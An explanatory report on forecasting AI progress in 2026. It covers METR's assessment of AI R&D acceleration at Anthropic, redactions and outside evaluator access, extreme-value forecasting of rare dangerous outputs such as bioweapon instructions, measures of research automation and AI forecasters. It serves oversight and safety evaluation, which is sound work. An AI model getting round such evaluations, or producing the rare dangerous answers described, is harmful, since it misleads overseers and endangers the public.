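Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and may not know how long their work would have taken without AI.

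Outsiders had objected to such figures before. In February, Anthropic researchers put their median productivity gain from Opus 4.6 at a factor of 2, and the average for Mythos Preview was 4, according to Todd. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold gain "very unlikely". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, estimated a factor of 1.6, and the AI Futures Project told Todd its estimate was similar.

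A wider survey by METR (2026) gives some reason for the doubts. Respondents said AI made them a median of three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew earlier studies had found that people overestimate their gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

The amount of code engineers produce is another rough measure. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was as good as the old and tried several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and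 conclusion.

These figures describe how much faster people work, while Anthropic's threshold concerns how much faster the models improve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why the two can be far apart. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. In the policy's example, each multiplies effective compute by three in a normal year, for a total of nine. For the total to reach 81 while training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must contribute a factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic improvement in one year.

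Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If their labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, and the compute stays the same, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra's range is about four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because researchers have already used up the easier ideas.

With the assumptions in this example, if AI makes researchers $u$ times as productive, overall progress becomes $(1+\sqrt{u})/2$ times as fast.

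| Estimate | Gain in researchers' productivity | Implied gain in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| Kwa, for spring 2026 | More than 2 times | More than 1.2 times |
| Anthropic staff, with Mythos Preview | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 times | 2.2 times |

So a twelvefold gain for each researcher and a doubling of overall progress could both be correct. Cotra notes that the staff polls fit her calculation well, but this supports the polls only mildly, because different assumptions about the importance of compute would give a very different answer.

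The outsiders' estimates for the spring may have been right at the time, since the models improved a lot by October. But their forecasts now look too low. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which just reaches the bottom of the range METR considered plausible. Anthropic's published estimates had also risen, from at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card.

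### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic improvements and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the removed material. METR cautions that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might disagree about what it meant.

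METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR added that criticising a company's redactions might affect METR's own future access, a problem for any evaluator that depends on a company's permission.

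Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its own policy.

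His argument is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a much weaker reason to have left the central estimate out of the public report in August, because a figure just below 2 would not help a competitor speed up its research.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock-market listing, published the same week, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

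They could disagree about this even if both accepted METR's estimate of 2. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as in the *fastest* sustained period before AI contributed much. If an earlier period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, Anthropic would need a figure of 2.4 to cross the threshold. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen, and METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration.

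Even on Anthropic's account, the public had little warning. In August, the company wrote that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Less than three months later, after it had finished training two more internal models, it wrote that it might be about to cross the threshold. If METR is right that the mid-July models may already have been past the threshold, the public may have had no warning, because the August report came out about a month after that.

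## Which forecasting practices would give more warning?

AI companies could probably give outsiders the most warning by telling them sooner what unreleased models can do. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview weeks before it announced the model, and during that time Anthropic's test results were more informative than any outsider's forecast. Forecasters could also make better use of public evidence, mainly by scoring their predictions and giving faster trends more weight. AI systems now forecast everyday events about as well as the best human forecasters, but there is little evidence that they can foresee jumps in AI capabilities.

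### Written forecasts before each training run

Before a training run, a company can ask its staff to write down probabilities for particular test results, and ask again when the model is finished but untested. It can also put the same questions to outsiders, who have less information. After the tests, someone who made none of the forecasts calculates the Brier scores. If the questions are sensitive, the company can publish a *hash*, a short code computed from the file of forecasts, and use it later to prove that nobody altered them.

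If staff do much better than outsiders, the company knows something that would be useful to share. If both groups miss in the same direction, they probably share a mistaken assumption. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has good evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers relative to skilled forecasters, and the comparison would provide some. They cite an analysis of 95 old predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'.

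The forecasts take only a few hours of staff time per model, but it takes a long time to learn much from them. Suppose that 30% of the events in question happen. A forecaster who always says 30% will average a Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says 10% will average 0.25. Luck affects each score so much that it takes more than 80 independent questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. A company that asks 15 questions about each of six models has 90 answers, but a model that does well on one test usually does well on others, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent answers would.

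A forecast can be wasted if the question is too vague to grade. The August 2026 blog post *hurtling through 2026* checks its author's predictions for the year. The prediction that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad came true in July, when several systems got perfect scores. The author couldn't grade another prediction, that AI would write a mathematics or computer science paper good enough for a top journal or conference. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but people disagreed about whether the agents could explain the results well enough to write the papers. Staff at AI developers may also hesitate to write down that the next model will probably be dangerous, so an outside body could collect their forecasts anonymously.

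### Several trends instead of one

A forecaster who isn't sure whether progress has sped up can keep both trend lines and give each a probability. At the end of 2025, one reasonable line for the FrontierMath benchmark led to a score of 60% a year later and another led to 96%. Suppose that the actual score will fall within 0.8 log-odds of whichever line is right about two-thirds of the time. The chance of a score of at least 90% then depends on how the forecaster uses the lines:

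| Method | Chance of at least 90% by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower line only | 1% |
| 80% weight on the slower line, 20% on the faster | 19% |
| One line halfway between the two | 30% |
| Equal weight on each line | 45% |
| Faster line only | 88% |

The best score reached 94% by September. A forecaster who ignored the faster trend line would have called this almost impossible, but giving that line even a 20% chance of being right would have been enough for a usable warning.

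The method takes almost no effort to use. But forecasters must choose the weights by judgement, and a forecaster who always takes the faster line seriously will raise more false alarms in quiet years. Forecasters should therefore update the weights as new results come in. For example, if a new model's score is four times as likely on the faster line as on the slower one, a weight of 20% on the faster line becomes 50%.

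### Harder tests before the old ones saturate

Sarma and colleagues note that when the MMLU exams appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. Less than three years later, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the leading models soon became hard to tell apart by their scores.

Testers can estimate when to start replacing a test from the pace of recent gains. Going from 20% to 90% is a gain of about 3.6 in log-odds. The best FrontierMath score gained about 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026, although corrections to the benchmark account for part of that. At that pace, the best score on a test would rise from 20% to 90% in about ten months. If a replacement takes a year to build, testers have to start while the old test still looks very hard, before any model reaches 20% on it.

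Building tests is expensive, especially if skilled people have to be timed on long tasks, and the answers can leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly filled in missing MMLU answer options 57% of the time, which suggests the questions may have been in its training data. They recommend adding new questions every month, generating some when the test is run and keeping others under strict access controls.

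A new test should give credit for intermediate steps, so that progress is visible before any model completes a whole task. When a test is revised, testers should also run the old and new versions on many of the same models. Doing so would have made METR's revised time horizons easier to compare with the old ones.

### Estimating rare behaviour from many samples

A company may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. A dangerous answer that never appears in the tests may appear many times after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate this risk from the small test.

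They start from the fact that a model can give different answers to the same request. A request that the model refuses a hundred times may still have a small probability $p$ of producing the dangerous answer. The researchers estimate $p$ for every request in the test and convert it into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

They then look only at the ten requests with the highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme values in a large sample follow one of three known patterns. The researchers assume the one called the *Gumbel* distribution, in which the scores of the riskiest requests lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds, then

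$$\ln\frac{1}{n} \approx a\psi_n + b$$

The ten requests determine $a$ and $b$, and the researchers extend the line to the number of requests they expect after release. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Here is an invented example in which that factor is 0.75:

| How rare the request is | −ln p | Chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
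| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.9 | 5% |

Small risks also add up. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider set of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest request were that close. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time,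 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the requests.

Measuring $p$ takes the most computation. A tester needs about 10,000 answers to a single request to see a one-in-10,000 answer once. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one exact dangerous sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but misses every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers and looked for a telltale word. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

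The researchers never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, but going from a thousand requests to a billion is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that people would send the same kinds of requests after release as in the test, but attackers change their approach when it fails. The method can warn a company about an existing model before millions of people use it, but it can't forecast what the next model will be able to do.

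### Measuring the automation of AI research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of automation and its effects that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Some are test results, and others describe how a company works:

| Measure | Possible sign of more automation | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes on computing | It rises | The company may simply be running larger experiments |
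| How researchers spend their time | Less writing code, more checking AI's work | People may classify the same work differently |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | It gets longer | Staff may rarely use the permissions |
| Training compute needed to reach a fixed score | It falls faster than before | People may have found the improvements |

Because each measure could have another explanation, Chan and colleagues recommend combining them. They would be particularly concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work. They would also compare safety research with research that makes models more capable, because automation may speed up one more than the other.

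Companies could calculate spending shares and headcounts from records they already keep. Tracking researchers' time takes more effort and raises privacy concerns, and tracing defects to AI-written work takes the most effort. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals.

Nobody has yet shown that these measures give early warning, but there are good reasons to record them. A monthly record starting in 2024 would have given METR a firmer baseline for its study of Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues consider research automation the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, but they expect companies to be reluctant to publish data on it while their competitors don't.

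### Showing unreleased models to outsiders

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a permanent team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models.

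METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence that this helps, although METR needed the company's permission to get access and to publish its findings. Legislation could reduce that dependence. In November, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Access takes up the company's staff time and creates a risk of leaks. The company could avoid much of that risk by instead telling a few outside bodies when it finishes a model and how the model scores on agreed tests, without saying how it trained the model. In 2026, this would have revealed to them the three internal models that Anthropic finished between July and October. But hospitals and software developers would have had no warning unless the outside bodies were free to alert them.

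### AI systems as forecasters

Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best AI forecasters with a team of ten professional human forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Tournament | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
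| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither 2026 result was statistically significant. In spring, the teams had 99 questions in common, and Metaculus hid the professionals' answers so the AI systems couldn't copy them. Nine of the ten people still beat every individual AI system. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did by summer. Adding more AI systems made the AI team worse, and the average score of all 274 was −12.08.

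In September, an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and another came second. The winner's developer had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, Hindustan Times reports. The cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports, from a separate comparison, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people had previously clearly led.

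Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so comparing them with newer AI systems depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each month. The institute acknowledges this and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without the teams that usually make them more accurate. It also objects that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions.

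Another objection is that AI systems may be copying the markets. The Forecasting Research Institute itself found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line*, an August 2026 critique, calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than those prices and that none demonstrably did better. An AI system that repeats the market price tells people nothing they couldn't look up, and an unfamiliar danger may have no market to copy.

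Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, and some of its evidence was out of date. It wrote in July that Metaculus professionals had won every tournament by a large margin, which was not true of the spring result. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, has the opposite interest. He wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) he says he now thinks it is close. The Metaculus results suggest that he is right about events a few months away.

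Scientific advances seem to be harder to forecast. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Models often recognised how a future advance would work. GPT-5.4, the most recent model tested, picked the right approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%.

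All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late, by a median of four months to more than two years. Some of that delay comes from the test's design. Every advance on the date questions had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for later dates would look too slow. A question about an AI benchmark avoids this problem because the researchers asked it in advance. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, they asked the models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any model had predicted. This is only one case, but it is the same mistake human forecasters usually make about AI.

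In a test of 100 questions about whether an advance in AI research would happen, people were right 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, which was given the same information. GPT-4o was an old model by then, and newer systems may do much better. Some of the people may also have partly remembered the results, although the researchers told them to skip anything they recognised.

For now, AI forecasters are most useful because they are cheap. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An organisation could therefore ask an AI system hundreds of detailed questions and score its answers alongside those of staff and outsiders.

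### Tying a forecast to an action

De Neufville points out that decision-makers often don't know what to do with a bare probability. They also need to know why the event is likely and what would make it more or less so. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the probability would change if people took a particular action. Experts have estimated, for example, how much safeguards would reduce the risk of an epidemic, and a government can use such an estimate to decide whether the safeguards are worth paying for.

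Sarma and colleagues also recommend choosing triggers for reassessment in advance. For example, plans that assume slow progress would need revision if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it largely automated more than half of AI research. The researchers warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and governments did not change course after any one of them. People argue about what a result means when it arrives, and the right response may depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

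That is a good argument against automatic responses that are expensive or hard to reverse. But if a trigger leads only to another discussion, people can keep talking until the ability arrives. An organisation could agree that a trigger starts a modest first step unless a named person refuses in writing, with reasons. For instance, a hospital might begin replacing its most vulnerable software and decide later whether to replace the rest.

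The trigger also has to suit the action. Security work should start when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, because starting after an attack would be too late. Sarma and colleagues think help for displaced workers can wait until there are observable effects on jobs and wages, if governments set up the programmes beforehand.

### Delay as a source of lead time

Better forecasts give earlier warning, but a company can also increase lead time by delaying the capability itself. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human values and intentions). He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

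The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is plausible because other companies are still training models, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Much of the recent progress has also come from stages after pretraining, which the delay doesn't cover. The delay gives the rest of the world almost no extra time, but it may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to protect the model better.

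Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. The wait doesn't apply to safety and security research. Amodei calls it an experiment and wants the US Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Two weeks is long enough for many automated tests but not for a study like the eight-week laboratory trial of biology beginners. The wait would also be more useful to outsiders if Anthropic gave them its first test results at the start.

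Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either measure. Anthropic chose the original start date, and it decides when the security work is good enough and what counts as safety research. Its October filing for a stock-market listing had also already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The blog accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Evaluators with employee-like access could confirm the dates, so delays and outside access would work better together.

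### A forecast sheet

Suppose that a group of hospitals wants to know when AI will be able to take over a well-defended computer network. The group's forecasters consider two trends. They give the slower one a weight of 70% and the faster one 30%, and combine them:

| Ability arrives by | Slower trend | Faster trend | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | 5% | 45% | 17% |
| 31 December 2027 | 20% | 80% | 38% |
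| 30 June 2028 | 45% | 95% | 60% |

They are considering separating old medical equipment from the rest of the network, which would take six months and cost $1 million. They estimate that a successful attack would cost $20 million and that, once the ability exists, there is a one-in-four chance that somebody will use it against them. The work would therefore save an average of $5 million if the ability arrives, so it is worth starting when the chance of the ability arriving within six months reaches about one in five.

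| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date written | 4 January 2027, with a review every month |
| Definition | An AI agent on public sale takes over version 2 of a named practice hospital network, with human defenders on duty, in at least five of ten attempts and for under $5,000 an attempt |
| How to settle it | Results published by the national body that runs the practice network |
| Probabilities | 17% by 30 June 2027, 38% by 31 December 2027, 60% by 30 June 2028 |
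| Trigger | An AI agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts, or the forecasters' probability for the next six months reaches 20% |
| Action | Start separating the old equipment within a week, unless the group's director refuses in writing and gives reasons |
| Scoring dates | 1 July 2027, 1 January 2028 and 1 July 2028 |

At 17%, the hospitals don't start yet. Suppose an AI agent succeeds once in ten attempts in early March and the full ability arrives in October. The hospitals start in March and finish in September, about a month before the full ability arrives. The three combined forecasts get an average Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the slower trend alone and 0.08 for the faster one. The forecasters should give the faster trend only a little more weight on their next sheet, because all three scores depend on a single event.
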